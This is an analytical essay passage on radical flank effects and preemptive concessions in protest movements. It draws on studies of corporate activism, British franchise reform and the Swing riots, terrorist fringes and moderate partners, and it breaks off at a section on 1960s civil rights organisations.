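Briscoe, Chin and Hambrick (2014), in *CEO Ideology as an Element of the Corporate Opportunity Structure*, treat a chief executive's liberalism or conservatism as a signal to employees who are considering activism. They found that the chief executive's ideology influenced activism more when the chief executive was powerful, the workforce was conservative or the movement was new. Because the study measures whether employees mobilise, it does not show that liberal executives grant more demands. Gupta and Briscoe, in *Organizational Political Ideology and Corporate Openness to Social Activism*, argue that companies with liberal members are more likely to concede because their decision-makers more readily accept that the company's activities are connected with the problem activists raise.

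A chief executive's politics may matter less in other decisions. Kellogg Insight's *What Drives Corporate Activism* describes a study of which companies signed public letters on social issues. The ideology of the chief executive, the senior managers, or the employees did not predict signing on its own. Signing a letter is different from giving in to a boycott, but the result is a reason not to infer a company's willingness to concede from one person's opinions.

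Of the company studies, only the work by Baron and colleagues deals directly with radical flanks. Their formal model has two firms, one that only maximises profit and one that regulates itself, and pairs both with a cooperative and a confrontational activist. In their experiment, the threat of hacking raised what Luders calls the disruption cost, and the firms offered the cooperative activist more to avoid being hacked. But the firms could choose how much to offer, so they could always look for a concession that would hurt them less than the hacking. Many real demands are all or nothing, and the experiment cannot show what radicals achieve when the only acceptable concession would hurt the target more than the worst the radicals can do.

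### When more pressure fails

A simple inequality shows the problem. Let *C* be the concession cost, *D* the disruption cost the target expects if it refuses, and *d* the disruption it expects to continue even if it concedes. Leaving repression aside, the target does better by conceding when

*C* < *D* − *d*

The right-hand side is the relief that conceding brings. Suppose a store expects to lose 50 units of trade by desegregating, and the boycott is costing it 10. If campaigners quadruple their pressure to 40, they will hurt the store badly, but it will still lose less by resisting than by desegregating. If instead all the stores in town agreed to desegregate on the same day, white customers would have no segregated store to go to, and the expected loss might fall to 5. The original boycott would then be enough, provided it ended with the agreement.

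The cost of conceding is prohibitive when it exceeds the most relief the movement could offer. Past that point, extra disruption gives the target more reason to spend money defending itself or suppressing the movement. Disruption can also raise the cost of conceding, because giving way to pressure can look like weakness and invite further demands, and this cost grows with the pressure. The Northern Irish ministers repeatedly described 1968 as a time of duress, and most thought it unwise to make a radical change under such conditions.

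Changing the demand works better when the target's fear of the concession is exaggerated, as it was in the Southern stores, because a trial or evidence from a similar business may correct it. It also works better when the cost comes from competition and rivals could move together, or when the campaign can separate an expensive demand from cheaper ones that are worth having in themselves. In each case the movement still needs enough pressure to make the target look for a way out.

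Radicals can raise a target's disruption cost while moderates lower its estimate of the concession cost. The local groups had already been raising the disruption cost for McDonald's when the Environmental Defense Fund lowered the company's estimate of the concession cost by persuading it that paper packaging would suit its restaurants as well as foam. Radicals who refuse every compromise are badly placed to lower that estimate, since the target has little reason to believe them when they say a concession would cost little. This may be the best explanation of why having both kinds of group could achieve more than having twice as many radicals.

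The Greenwood campaigns suggest that changing the demand and the target can succeed where repeating the same approach would not. The town's officials defeated the voter registration drive, and they presumably saw black voters as a threat to their hold on office. But black shoppers also boycotted the downtown merchants for 20 months. In *Black Economic Boycotts of the Civil Rights Era Still Offer Lessons*, the historian Kevin Young (2024) reports that the boycott brought changes to the city's hiring practices in 1964. He argues that the whole movement won by hurting white business owners rather than by winning white sympathy. The two Greenwood campaigns also differed in tactics, so comparing them cannot show which difference mattered most.

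Making a smaller demand is risky because the target may grant it to avoid granting the larger one. Northern Ireland's moderates called a truce in response to a plan that left out one of the movement's central demands, and the radicals divided the movement by continuing to march. Whether the plan was a first step toward meeting the movement's demands or a way to avoid meeting the rest depended on what pressure remained once the truce began.

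## Preemptive concessions to moderates

A target sometimes concedes because of what it expects to happen next, even though it could live with the pressure it faces now. It makes a preemptive concession when it gives something to moderates in order to avoid a worse outcome at the hands of radicals. In outline, this happens in four steps:

1. Radicals make the target expect that refusing everyone will lead to something worse than the present disruption.
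2. The target looks for a settlement that would cost it less.
3. Moderates offer one.
4. The settlement draws members and sympathisers away from the radicals, so the danger falls.

The target has to decide at the third step, when the fourth is still a forecast.

### A worked example

The earlier inequality treated disruption as a known quantity, but escalation is a risk, so it needs probabilities. Let *C* be the concession cost, as before, and let *D* now stand only for the disruption that a concession would end. *E* is what the target would lose if the radicals escalated. The chance of escalation is *p* if the target refuses and *q* if it concedes. The target concedes when

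*C* < *D* + (*p* − *q*)*E*

The numbers below are invented to illustrate this, with *E* set at 100 throughout.

| Situation | *C* | *D* | *p* | *q* | Right-hand side | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective moderate partner | 20 | 5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 25 | Concedes |
| No effective partner | 20 | 5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 5 | Resists |
| Expensive demand, risk doubled | 60 | 5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 55 | Resists |

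In the first row, ending the present disruption is worth only 5 to the target, and the other 20 comes from fear of escalation. In the second row, the radicals are just as threatening, but the target does not concede because a deal would not reduce the threat. Doubling *p* in that row would make no difference if *q* doubled too. In the third row, the partner is effective and the radicals are much more dangerous, but the target still resists because the demand costs too much.

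A target may gain more from a smaller concession than from the one moderates want. Suppose the target in the first row could make a token concession that costs 5, ends the same disruption and lowers *q* only to 0.2. It would avoid expected losses of 15 and come out 10 ahead, compared with 5 ahead under the full concession. So a target that fears radicals has an incentive to look for the smallest concession that will quieten them. Moderates get the full concession only if they can credibly turn down the token one.

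*Shared Terrains* (Macías Medellín, 2020), a master's thesis on campaigns against governments, similarly argues that rulers consider both what they would lose by refusing and what assurance moderates can give that they will keep their promises. Macías Medellín expects moderates to be more believable if they do not coordinate with armed radicals. In data from 1955 to 2013, he found that campaigns in which moderates and radicals operated separately won concessions more often than violent campaigns did, but no more often than campaigns in which the two coordinated, which fits his theory poorly.

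The inequality leaves out repression, which might lower *p* with less loss to the target than a concession would. It also assumes that the target can estimate the probabilities. In practice, members of a government may agree that a threat is serious but disagree about whether a deal would reduce it.

### Giving away votes instead of money

In the nineteenth century, European elites repeatedly extended the vote to people who were likely to tax them. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argued that the elites did this mainly to prevent revolution. But this leaves the question of why they didn't just hand out money during a crisis, which would have cost them less and which they could have stopped once the crisis was over.

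Acemoglu and Robinson answer that the poor knew this too. Their model has two players, a rich elite and a poor majority. The poor can mount a revolution only in occasional periods. When they can, the elite can either tax itself and share out the proceeds or extend the vote. Extending the vote is irreversible in the model and lets the majority set taxes from then on. The poor then decide whether to revolt. A revolt always succeeds, but it destroys part of the country's wealth.

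Some invented numbers show how the argument works. Suppose a poor household has an income of 1 a year without help, 2 in any year when the rich pay the highest workable tax, and 1.5 in every year after a revolution. Suppose people value next year's income at 90% of this year's, and let *s* be the chance that the danger returns in any given year. Starting from a dangerous year, a household that accepts temporary payments receives the equivalent of

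2 − 0.9(1 − *s*)

a year. If the danger returns in three years out of five, that comes to 1.64, which beats revolution, and the elite can keep its monopoly on power. If it returns in one year out of twenty, temporary payments are worth only about 1.15. The poor will revolt unless they get the vote, which is worth 2 every year.

So the elite extends the vote when the threat is rare and redistributes money when the threat is frequent. Oddly, a better organised working class is therefore less likely to win the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may explain why Germany, which had by far the largest left-wing party in Europe, got a welfare state well before it got full democracy in 1919. Britain and France, with weaker socialist parties, extended the vote earlier.

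The article's single cut-off between the two cases is too simple. At intermediate values of *s*, the poor may accept temporary payments because they expect to get the vote at the next crisis. Readers who need the article's exact results will also need the correction posted by Acemoglu and Robinson (2018).

The point about credibility is the useful one for the conditional claim. If the target can withdraw a concession as soon as the radicals go quiet, people have less reason to abandon the radicals, and *q* stays close to *p*. A target usually gives up more by making a binding concession, but doing so lowers *q* further. A target that insists on being able to withdraw its concessions may therefore have nothing to offer that would relieve the pressure.

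However, this model contains no moderates. It treats the poor as a single player, so the people who make the threat also receive the concession. Acemoglu and Robinson note that giving the vote to only some of the poor would be worthless as a commitment if the new voters remained outnumbered. Yet Britain's Reform Act of 1832 extended the vote mainly to property owners and better-off tenants. The prime minister, Earl Grey, told Parliament that nobody was more opposed to universal suffrage than he was, and that he was "reforming to preserve, not to overthrow". The Act looks more like a preemptive concession to moderates than like the bargain in the model, although Acemoglu and Robinson say that adding a middle class would allow for gradual extensions of the vote.

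They also consider other explanations for reform: changing values, competition between parties and pressure from the middle class. They accept that all of these probably contributed but give most weight to the threat of revolution, partly because of the timing. Lord John Russell proposed extending the vote to better-off workers several times in the 1850s, to head off a revival of radicalism, but the House of Commons was largely hostile because it saw no need for reform. Parliament passed a much larger reform in 1867, after a recession and riots in London's Hyde Park. Competition between parties explains this poorly, since the Conservatives passed the reform and then lost the next election. The reform also increased the number of voters by 145% in the boroughs, but by only 45% in the counties, where the Conservatives were strongest.

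Unrest came before reform in this history, but unrest was common and often no reform followed. The Luddite riots began in 1811, and the Peterloo massacre took place in 1819, more than a decade before the first Reform Act.

### The Swing riots and the Reform Act

*Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (Aidt and Franck, 2015) offers a better test because it compares places as well as dates. In August 1830, farm labourers in Kent began a wave of riots that spread through southern and eastern England. Rioters burned haystacks, smashed threshing machines and extorted money and food. Farmers and landowners received threatening letters, many of them signed by a mythical Captain Swing, who gave the riots their name.

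Most of the riots fell between two general elections. The second, in the spring of 1831, was in effect a referendum on a reform bill proposed by Grey's Whig government. The Whigs and a few Radicals supported the bill, and most Tories opposed it. In the average English constituency, the share of seats held by Whigs and Radicals rose from 42.9% to 56.6%.

Aidt and Franck mapped 2,818 riots and counted those within 10 kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies. They controlled for earlier support for the Whigs, the influence of local patrons, the mix of jobs and other differences. Each additional riot nearby was associated with a 0.47-percentage-point increase in the Whig and Radical share. They say this explains about half of the national shift. Their own figures, in which the riots raise the share from 42.9% to 48.1%, put it closer to two-fifths.

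Two further methods gave larger effects. Matching similar constituencies with and without riots gave an effect of about 11 of the 13.7 points. The other method used travel time from Sevenoaks, the village where the riots began, to isolate differences that came from how the riots spread along the roads. It gave an effect of 2.53 points per riot. With an average of 9.5 riots near each constituency, this implies that the Whigs and Radicals would have fallen to about 33% without the riots. That is possible, but the smaller estimates seem safer.

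Aidt and Franck argue that the Whigs would not have won their majority without the riots, but this depends on which estimate is right. On the smallest estimate, the Whigs would still have held about 52% of English seats, while on the larger ones they would have fallen short of a majority. Even 52% might not have been enough to pass the bill, since it had passed an earlier Commons vote by 302 to 301.

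The evidence that the riots had some effect is fairly good. They did not predict how a constituency had voted in 1830, before most of them took place, and riots between 50 and 75 kilometres away made no clear difference in 1831. The result also held after controlling for local petitions, spending on poor relief and how harshly rioters were sentenced.

The case fits the four steps in that the voters and local patrons were the target and the Whigs had a limited reform ready. It differs in one important way, because the rioters were landless labourers rather than a radical wing of the reform movement. They were probably driven mainly by poverty and mechanisation, they had no organised link with the campaign for reform, and the bill did not offer them the vote.

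Aidt and Franck argue that voters who had seen riots up close feared what might happen if radical politicians took charge of the rioters. On this account, a limited reform lowered *q* by satisfying the middle-class and upper-class dissidents who might have led a revolution, while troops and courts dealt with the labourers. The election returns show that voters near the riots changed sides, but Aidt and Franck infer the reason.

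Aidt and Franck's later article on how MPs voted in March 1831, *What motivates an oligarchic elite to democratize?* (2019), found that rural unrest had no such influence. Violent unrest in towns had some, and peaceful agitation and mass support for reform played an important part. MPs were also more likely to support the bill if they sat for places in counties that stood to gain seats. The Swing riots therefore seem to have had their effect through voters who lived nearby, while MPs responded more to organised public opinion.

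The final stage looks more like an ordinary radical flank effect. The House of Lords rejected the bill in the autumn of 1831, and in May 1832 Grey offered to resign. Riots broke out in the industrial towns of the Midlands and the North, and there is some evidence that middle-class reform organisations supported them. The king then abandoned his attempt to form a Tory government and promised to create enough new lords to pass the bill. Grey was a moderate with a finished bill and a majority in the Commons, which made him an obvious person for the king to concede to.

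Aidt and Franck count five hurdles that the bill had to clear and test the effect of the riots on one of them. Their study cannot explain why the Whig leaders wanted reform, since those leaders had supported it long before the riots. Aidt and Franck also think that Parliament would have reformed itself eventually, though not in 1832. In *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, Aidt, Leon and colleagues summarise this and their other studies of Europe and Africa, and report that credible threats of revolution repeatedly led to preemptive reform.

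### Concessions that strengthen hardliners

The fourth step can also go wrong, because a deal may leave the radicals more dangerous than before. Duck of Minerva's *Negotiating with Terrorists* (2012) gives the example of ETA, the armed Basque separatist group, which killed 73 people between 1968 and 1977. After Spain granted the Basque region partial autonomy, ETA killed 235 people in three years. Spain was moving from dictatorship to democracy at the same time, so the concession may not have caused the increase, but it clearly did not bring a quick end to the violence.

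In *Conciliation, Counterterrorism, and Patterns of Terrorist Violence* (2005), the political scientist Ethan Bueno de Mesquita explains how a government concession could make a terrorist organisation more militant without changing any member's views. Only the more moderate members accept the offer, and once they leave, the extremists control the organisation.

Kydd and Walter (2002), in *Sabotaging the Peace*, describe a different problem, in which extremists use violence to exploit distrust between moderates on the two sides of a peace negotiation. An attack just before a deal can make a government wonder whether its partner is unable to stop the violence or secretly content with it. The government may then reject a deal that moderates on both sides wanted. Whether moderates are an acceptable partner therefore depends partly on how much control they actually have over radicals.

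A third worry is that conceding rewards escalation. If officials ignore years of petitions and then give way after a riot, other groups may conclude that riots work.

In the worked example, all three effects raise *q* or *C*. If a deal raised the chance of escalation from 0.3 to 0.4, the right-hand side would be 5 − 10, or −5. The target would then refuse even a concession that cost it nothing.

Bueno de Mesquita argues that governments may still gain from conceding, because former militants who accept a deal can make counterterrorism more effective by helping the government against those who refuse it. They have a reason to help, since a government that depends on them is more likely to keep its promises. This is another way to solve Acemoglu and Robinson's credibility problem, without an irreversible concession. A rise in violence soon after a deal therefore isn't proof that the deal was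 a mistake.

The pattern may not be general. *Moving Beyond Deterrence* examined Israeli state actions towards Palestinians between 1987 and 2004. Repressive actions were either unrelated to later terrorism or followed by more of it, while conciliatory actions were generally associated with decreases, depending on the period. This is evidence against the view that conciliation regularly makes violence worse, but it does not settle the question, because governments choose when to be conciliatory, perhaps when violence is already falling.

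Concessions can reward escalation, but refusing them can also help the radicals. If moderates never win anything, their followers may decide that moderation is pointless and join the radicals. A target can limit the risk of rewarding escalation by conceding before a crisis, or by granting only what moderates have long asked for. Early concessions are hard to get, though, because many targets see no need to move until they are frightened, as Russell discovered in the 1850s.

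Most of this evidence concerns armed groups. When moderates leave an armed organisation, the members who remain have weapons and can do great damage even in small numbers. A boycott or strike needs wide participation, so radicals who lose most of their sympathisers will usually become less dangerous, even if those who remain are angrier. The selection Bueno de Mesquita describes should therefore matter less for lawful movements, except where a small group can cause serious disruption by itself.

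### Real gains and co-optation

The fact that a target has made a deal with moderates does not show that they gained much from it. William Gamson's study of American protest groups separated two kinds of success. A group wins acceptance when its opponents come to treat it as a legitimate representative of its supporters. It wins new advantages when those supporters get what the group was asking for. Combining the two gives four outcomes:

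| | New advantages | No new advantages |
|---|---|---|
| **Acceptance** | Full response | Co-optation |
| **No acceptance** | Preemption | Collapse |

Gamson's "preemption", which is easily confused with preemptive concession, is an outcome in which a group's supporters receive benefits but the group itself goes unrecognised. A preemptive concession to moderates is a reason for making a deal, and it can produce any of Gamson's outcomes, depending on the group. When McDonald's gave up foam, the Environmental Defense Fund got something like a full response. The Citizen's Clearinghouse, which had run the boycott, got the policy without recognition, which is preemption in Gamson's sense.

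Whether a case counts as co-optation also depends on when researchers score it. The Environmental Defense Fund's place on the task force would have counted as co-optation until McDonald's gave up foam. A study that stops when talks begin will count too many co-optations, and one that relies on announcements will miss cases where the target later drops its promises.

A frightened target prefers the smallest concession that works, so researchers should expect some co-optation whenever radicals are effective. To tell co-optation from a real gain, they can check whether the moderates had asked for the change before the crisis, whether the target had already planned it, and whether it lasted after the pressure stopped. The last test is the most demanding and follows from Acemoglu and Robinson's argument about temporary payments.

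The Reform Act does well on such checks. The Whigs had wanted a limited reform for years, the previous Tory governments had firmly opposed one, and the new voters kept their votes when the unrest ended. But the electorate grew only from 2–3% of the English population to 4–6%, by Aidt and Franck's figures. For middle-class reformers this was a full response. The farm labourers whose riots had helped to elect the reforming majority got neither acceptance nor the vote, and the Whigs did not seek their support before or after the Act.

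## What makes a moderate group an acceptable partner

Earl Grey made a good partner for the king in 1832 because he held office and could carry out the settlement himself. Most moderate groups hold no office, so a target has to judge what a deal with them would be worth. Four properties matter most:

1. **Respectability.** The target can deal with the group in public without losing much support of its own.
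2. **Independence.** The group does not direct the radicals, answer to them or depend on them.
3. **Standing.** The people who are protesting accept that the group speaks for at least some of them.
4. **Delivery.** The group can make a settlement hold, by keeping its members to the terms and its sympathisers away from the radicals.

A moderate group's respectability and independence mainly reduce the downsides of a deal for the target, while its standing and ability to deliver determine how much the deal would reduce the risk of escalation.

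### Respectable women in Texas

The Texas women's movement shows what a respectable group can achieve with and without radicals nearby. University of Texas School of Law's *Texas Equal Rights Amendment* credits the state's equal rights amendment to the Texas Federation of Business and Professional Women's Clubs and its past president Hermine Tobolowsky, a Dallas lawyer. She first testified to the legislature in 1957. Texas Women's Foundation's *Hermine Tobolowsky Mother of the Texas ERA* describes some of the legislators as "amused". The amendment reached the state senate in 1959, but voters did not get to approve it until November 1972.

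A federation of working women's clubs was an easy group for politicians to meet, but respectability alone won it little for more than ten years. *Are You One of Those Women?* attributes part of the later success to the older organisations publicly distancing themselves from radicals. They could not do this before a radical wing existed, so its arrival may have given them something new to offer.

Other things changed too. By 1971 the bill's sponsors included Frances Farenthold and Barbara Jordan, and Congress passed a federal equal rights amendment in 1972. One state's history is not enough to separate the radicals' contribution from that of sympathetic legislators or a national change of opinion.

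In Texas, it hardly mattered whether the clubs could restrain anyone. Legislators were not making concessions to prevent unrest, and a constitutional amendment would stand either way. Moderates can evidently benefit from a contrast with radicals even when nobody fears escalation.

### Independence needs an audience

Chenoweth and Schock compared two Asian uprisings in which the unarmed protesters were clearly separate from armed insurgents. When mass protests against the dictator Ferdinand Marcos began in the Philippines in 1983, communist guerrillas had been fighting there since 1969. In Burma, ethnic and communist rebels had been fighting in the countryside for decades when millions joined protests in 1988.

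The Filipino elite and middle class had turned against Marcos but feared a communist revolution, and the unarmed opposition gave them an alternative. The US State Department cultivated the same opposition for similar reasons, and the United States eventually abandoned Marcos, who fell in 1986. Burma's military government was much more isolated. The countries closest to it, Thailand, Japan and China, kept supporting it. The government cited the distant insurgencies to justify crushing the protests in the cities.

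Chenoweth and Schock conclude that the armed groups had no net effect in the Philippines and a weak negative one in Burma. The protesters were about equally independent of the insurgents in both countries, but elites with influence over the government were looking for a moderate alternative only in the Philippines, and these elites were mostly outside the government. Independence from insurgents therefore cannot replace elite receptivity.

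Moderates also find it harder to claim independence as the radicals grow stronger. *Strength in Weakness*, a conference paper on the Israeli settlement movement, reports that weak radical flanks helped the settlers expand Israeli control in the West Bank between 1967 and 1983 and again from 1997, while a strong flank in the early and mid-1990s damaged their reputation and election prospects. One proposed reason is that the movement's centre cannot plausibly deny responsibility when the flank is strong. This is a problem for any theory based on fear, because the radicals must be strong enough to worry the target but weak enough for the moderates to disown them.

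### How respectability can cost a group its standing

A target prefers to deal with a group that asks for little and is pleasant about it, but those qualities can make protesters doubt that the group will push hard on their behalf. When the target publicises its meetings with the group, critics inside the movement can cite them as evidence that the group's leaders have sold out. If enough members leave, the group may no longer speak for the people the target wanted to calm.

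An early version of this dispute divided black American leaders. *Infighting and Insurrection* (Ghaziani and Kretschmer, 2019) describes how Booker T. Washington advocated gradual progress and accommodation to white oppression. In 1903, W.E.B. Du Bois acknowledged Washington's standing but wrote that black Americans had a duty to oppose part of the work of "their greatest leader".

A group can also lose members by moving towards its radicals. The National Organization for Women decided to support abortion rights at the urging of its radical East Coast chapters. Some conservative members from Ohio walked out over the decision and later formed the Women's Equity Action League. A split like this can create a group that is clearly independent of the radicals, but at first the new group can speak only for the members who left to form it.

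Ghaziani and Kretschmer stress that disagreement within a movement doesn't have to split it and can help activists work out what they want. A moderate group might therefore do best to disagree with the radicals openly while staying in the same movement. It can also protect its standing by setting careful terms for its dealings with the target, as the Environmental Defense Fund did by taking no payment from McDonald's.

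The African National Congress (ANC) led unarmed campaigns against apartheid throughout the 1950s, and the South African government responded with arrests and harsher laws. By the early 1960s, ANC leaders believed that more militant organisations would overtake them unless they took up arms. In Chenoweth and Schock's account, the ANC created an armed wing, the government imprisoned the wing's entire high command, and civil resistance stopped. The ANC had given up its independence from armed struggle to protect its standing. The government had helped put it in that position by refusing to deal with it when it was unarmed.

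*Better the Devil You Know?* (Belgioioso, Costalli and Gleditsch 2019) uses the Tamil independence movement in Sri Lanka to show what happens when moderates lack standing. Several Tamil parties formed the Tamil United Front in 1972, after a decade of failed attempts to win autonomy within a federal state. The Front never became the leading representative of the Tamil population and failed to isolate the militants. By the late 1970s the Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam, an armed group that had begun on the fringe, were taking over the leading role. The civil war that followed ended in 2009 with a decisive government victory.

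The case fits, but the direction of causation is uncertain. One witness to the Front's poor leadership was a prominent figure in the rival group that became the Tigers. The Sri Lankan government had also shut the main Tamil parties out of political influence, which left the moderates with little to show their followers. A target that complains of having no one to negotiate with may itself have weakened its potential partners.

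### Terrorism on the fringe and leaders in control

The most direct quantitative test of delivery also comes from Belgioioso and colleagues. In their version of preemptive concession, attacks by a small terrorist group make a government fear a much larger armed conflict. They expect the government to have most confidence in a deal with moderates when the campaign has a central leadership and clear lines of authority, because its leaders can tell supporters to stay peaceful and negotiate for the whole campaign.

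The study covers 307 campaign-years between 1946 and 2006, each being one year of a mainly nonviolent campaign that had at least 1,000 participants and sought a major political change, such as a new regime or secession. It counts a year as having fringe terrorism if groups with political goals similar to the campaign's carried out at least three attacks. It counts a campaign as making substantial gains if the government changed policy, removed a leader, opened negotiations or gave in completely. Some of these gains, such as negotiations, were therefore access rather than policy change, but the main result also held when only complete success was counted.

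Campaigns made substantial gains in 46% of the years with fringe terrorism and 36% of the years without it. They made such gains in 40% of the years with hierarchical leadership and 37% of the years without it. Either difference could easily be due to chance.

The theory concerns the combination of terrorism and a hierarchical campaign, so Belgioioso and colleagues included an interaction between the two in their statistical model. It measures how much the effect of terrorism changes when the campaign is hierarchical. The estimated interaction was large, at 1.706 with a standard error of 0.554. The model controlled for the campaign's size and duration, repression, democracy, national income and the Cold War.

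This number is not a change in percentage points. The model is a probit, in which each factor moves a score up or down and the score is then converted into a probability. To see what the coefficients mean, suppose that a campaign with neither feature has a 40% chance of substantial gains in a given year. The chances for otherwise identical campaigns would be:

| | No fringe terrorism | Fringe terrorism |
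|---|---|---|
| **No central hierarchy** | 40% | 43% |
| **Central hierarchy** | 24% | 86% |

The 40% is an assumption, and the other figures are calculated from it and the published coefficients. The 86% is very uncertain. It would be about 50% if the true interaction were at the bottom of its 95% confidence interval and the other coefficients stayed the same. There are also few data on the most important cases, the years with both fringe terrorism and hierarchical leadership. Slightly under a third of all years had the first and a similar share had the second, so if the two were unrelated, only about thirty years had both. Several of those probably came from the same campaigns.

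Belgioioso and colleagues found no comparable interaction for riots, or for all violent flanks combined. They interpret the riot result as support for their theory, since a riot does not show that anybody could organise a war. The combined result is harder to reconcile with the theory, because it includes guerrilla attacks, which should frighten a government at least as much as a few terrorist attacks.

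### Two governments that gave ground

Belgioioso and colleagues describe campaigns in Thailand and Albania to show how the process works. They chose both because the theory should hold there if it holds anywhere, so the cases illustrate the argument better than they test it.

In 2005 the Thai government took the publisher Sondhi Limthongkul's talk show off television, and he began holding weekly rallies against the prime minister, Thaksin Shinawatra. In January 2006 attackers targeted Thaksin and the justice ministry. In February a broad coalition, the People's Alliance for Democracy, joined Sondhi's campaign. Sondhi repeatedly called for peaceful rallies, and Belgioioso and colleagues found no evidence that the Alliance had organised the attacks. On 24 February Thaksin called new elections, explaining that "ill-intentioned people" were trying to infiltrate the protests and start violence.

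Thaksin's explanation fits the theory, though a politician in retreat has an interest in presenting himself as a peacemaker. Later events fit the theory less well. The Alliance kept protesting, the main opposition parties boycotted the election, and the army overthrew Thaksin in September. His opponents did not accept his concession as a settlement, so the case offers little evidence of delivery.

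In Albania, communist rule was weakening in November 1990 when attackers lynched police officers and struck public buildings. The country's leader, Ramiz Alia, warned of anarchy. In December, moderates formed the Democratic Party with the tacit consent of the communist leadership. One of the new party's leaders blamed the violence on "hooligans and provocateurs" and called for peaceful dialogue. Alia met the party's leaders, dismissed five members of the politburo and promised multiparty elections. The communists later joined the opposition in a coalition government.

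The Democratic Party was respectable enough for Alia to meet and had publicly condemned the violence. Its control over events was less clear, because press reports described tanks and gunfire in Tirana in February 1991. The November violence also looks more like rioting than planned terrorism, and riots made no difference in the statistical study. Other communist governments in eastern Europe had fallen over the previous year, which gave Alia good reason to compromise whether or not anyone attacked the police.

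### Discipline as a worry

Macías Medellín raises a reasonable objection to the emphasis on hierarchy. A government may hesitate to concede to a very well organised movement, because the movement could use that organisation to break the agreement and start a war. He thinks rulers want moderates to assure them that they will be safe, that they will keep some share of power, and that nobody will wreck the negotiations, so he stresses that moderates should keep apart from armed groups. His example is Chile between 1983 and 1989, when the military government faced mass protests and an armed group, the Manuel Rodríguez Patriotic Front. The government offered the moderate middle classes debt relief, political space and the return of exiles, and did not approach the Front.

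His results on leadership conflict with those of Belgioioso and colleagues. Campaigns that mixed peaceful and violent action won concessions less often in all six of his models when they had hierarchical leaders, although the difference was statistically significant at the 5% level in only one. Belgioioso and colleagues' estimates imply that hierarchy should have helped these campaigns a great deal.

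The two studies took their campaigns from versions of the same database, so they probably disagree because they classified violence and success differently. Macías Medellín counted attacks anywhere in the country that year without checking that they were connected to the campaign, and he included smaller concessions in his measure of success. Belgioioso and colleagues seem to have matched attacks to campaigns more carefully. Still, a finding that reverses under a different classification is weak evidence that a partner needs a central command.

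A central leadership gives a government somebody to sign an agreement with, but it also makes a group easier to weaken through arrests. Chenoweth and Schock think that the armed struggle may have helped the anti-apartheid movement slightly between 1983 and 1994. The main unarmed organisation in those years, the United Democratic Front, left much of its leadership to local groups, which allowed it to survive when the government arrested prominent figures. Ghaziani and Kretschmer review older research which found that organisations demanding strict obedience from their members are more likely to split.

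### Why violence is a poor strategy even so

Chenoweth and Schock found that armed groups brought no overall benefit to the 106 nonviolent campaigns they studied between 1900 and 2006. Of the 48 campaigns that took place alongside an armed group, 46% fully achieved their aims, compared with 60% of the 58 without one. This difference could be due to chance.

Chenoweth and Schock did find that armed flanks probably harm campaigns by reducing participation. After adjusting for national population, campaigns with an armed flank had about 50,000 participants at their peak, compared with about 100,000 for the others, and larger campaigns succeeded more often. But the cause could run the other way, because people in a small, struggling campaign may be more tempted to take up arms. Chenoweth and Schock acknowledge this and call their results suggestive.

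Tompkins (2015), in *A Quantitative Reevaluation of Radical Flank Effects within Nonviolent Campaigns*, found that a radical flank made state repression more likely and more severe, and that fewer people mobilised afterwards, though overall progress did not necessarily suffer. The added repression is a reason standing and organisation would matter, since a campaign has to survive before anyone can negotiate with it.

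The studies conflict less than they appear to, because Chenoweth and Schock estimated an average over all campaigns, while Belgioioso and colleagues found an advantage in a small subset and almost nothing elsewhere. Belgioioso and colleagues also believe that encouraging violence normally does a nonviolent campaign more harm than good. Violence drives away participants and supporters, and it may prevent strong moderate organisations from forming. Belgioioso and colleagues found no case in their data where a mainstream organisation had arranged or colluded in terrorism.

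Their theory also implies that moderates could not produce the effect deliberately. The government concedes because it believes the moderates are a safe alternative to the terrorists. Moderates who encouraged the attacks would destroy that belief if anyone found out, and they would also strengthen a rival that wants to replace them.

All of this evidence is observational. Governments, moderates and terrorists react to one another, and a government that is already weakening may both attract more terrorism and make more concessions. Belgioioso and colleagues checked that the attacks came before the concessions within each year. This rules out the simplest form of reverse causation, but something else, such as a weakening regime, could still have caused both.

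### Lawful protest and civil disobedience

These findings apply poorly to peaceful movements in democracies. Most of the campaigns took place under governments that offered few legal ways to seek change. The few in democracies were unusual and often involved separatists whose demands threatened the state itself. Governments that fear civil war also have far more to gain from a settlement than companies facing another month of pickets.

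The label "moderate" also means something different in these databases, where it covers groups that organised strikes, boycotts, sit-ins and mass civil disobedience, often to bring down a government. In a democratic reform movement, people who did that would usually be the radicals. The studies therefore compare armed groups with what would elsewhere count as a radical flank, and they cannot show whether civil disobedience helps lobbyists. The absence of any effect from riots does not show this either, because sit-ins and riots are different kinds of action.

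Experiments come closer to the peaceful case. In one study in *The Radical Flank*, an article in Global Environmental Psychology, people who saw moderate and radical activists in direct contrast identified more with the moderates and supported them more. In a second study, the radicals lost support, and the effects depended on how sympathetic people already were to the cause. These results support the part of the Texas account in which moderates benefit from comparison, but the studies measured public opinion rather than concessions, so they don't show that politicians respond in the same way.

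Respectability, independence and standing should matter in peaceful disputes for much the same reasons as in violent ones, though the stakes are lower. Delivery probably matters less. A lawful campaign group can promise to end its own boycott but not other people's, and the target usually knows this. The less the target concedes, the more this matters. The Environmental Defense Fund could not have called off the local campaign against McDonald's, but it did not need to, because giving up foam met the campaigners' main demand. If the company had insisted on recycling the foam instead, it would have needed a partner able to persuade those campaigners to accept less than they wanted, and the Fund had little standing with them.

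## Federal concessions to civil rights leaders in the 1960s

The American civil rights movement is a better test of the peaceful case. Its main organisations used lawful protest and civil disobedience in a democracy, though one that kept most black Southerners from voting. Presidents and private donors had to choose among groups that all opposed segregation but disagreed about how to end it. Haines ranked seven of them from the most moderate to the most radical:

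1. the National Urban League, which worked on jobs, training and housing;
2. the NAACP, which lobbied Congress and brought lawsuits;
3. the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund, a separate organisation of lawyers;
4. the Southern Regional Council, an interracial body that documented abuses and trained activists;
5. the Southern Christian Leadership Conference (SCLC), led by the minister Martin Luther King Jr.;
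6. the Congress of Racial Equality (CORE), whose Freedom Riders challenged segregation on long-distance buses;
7. the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC), which led many sit-ins and voter registration drives.

The Nation of Islam, a black separatist group, was more radical than any of these. Its best-known speaker, Malcolm X, called integration a delusion and nonviolence cowardly. King's organisation was therefore radical compared with the NAACP but moderate compared with the Nation of Islam.

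### Who gave, and to whom

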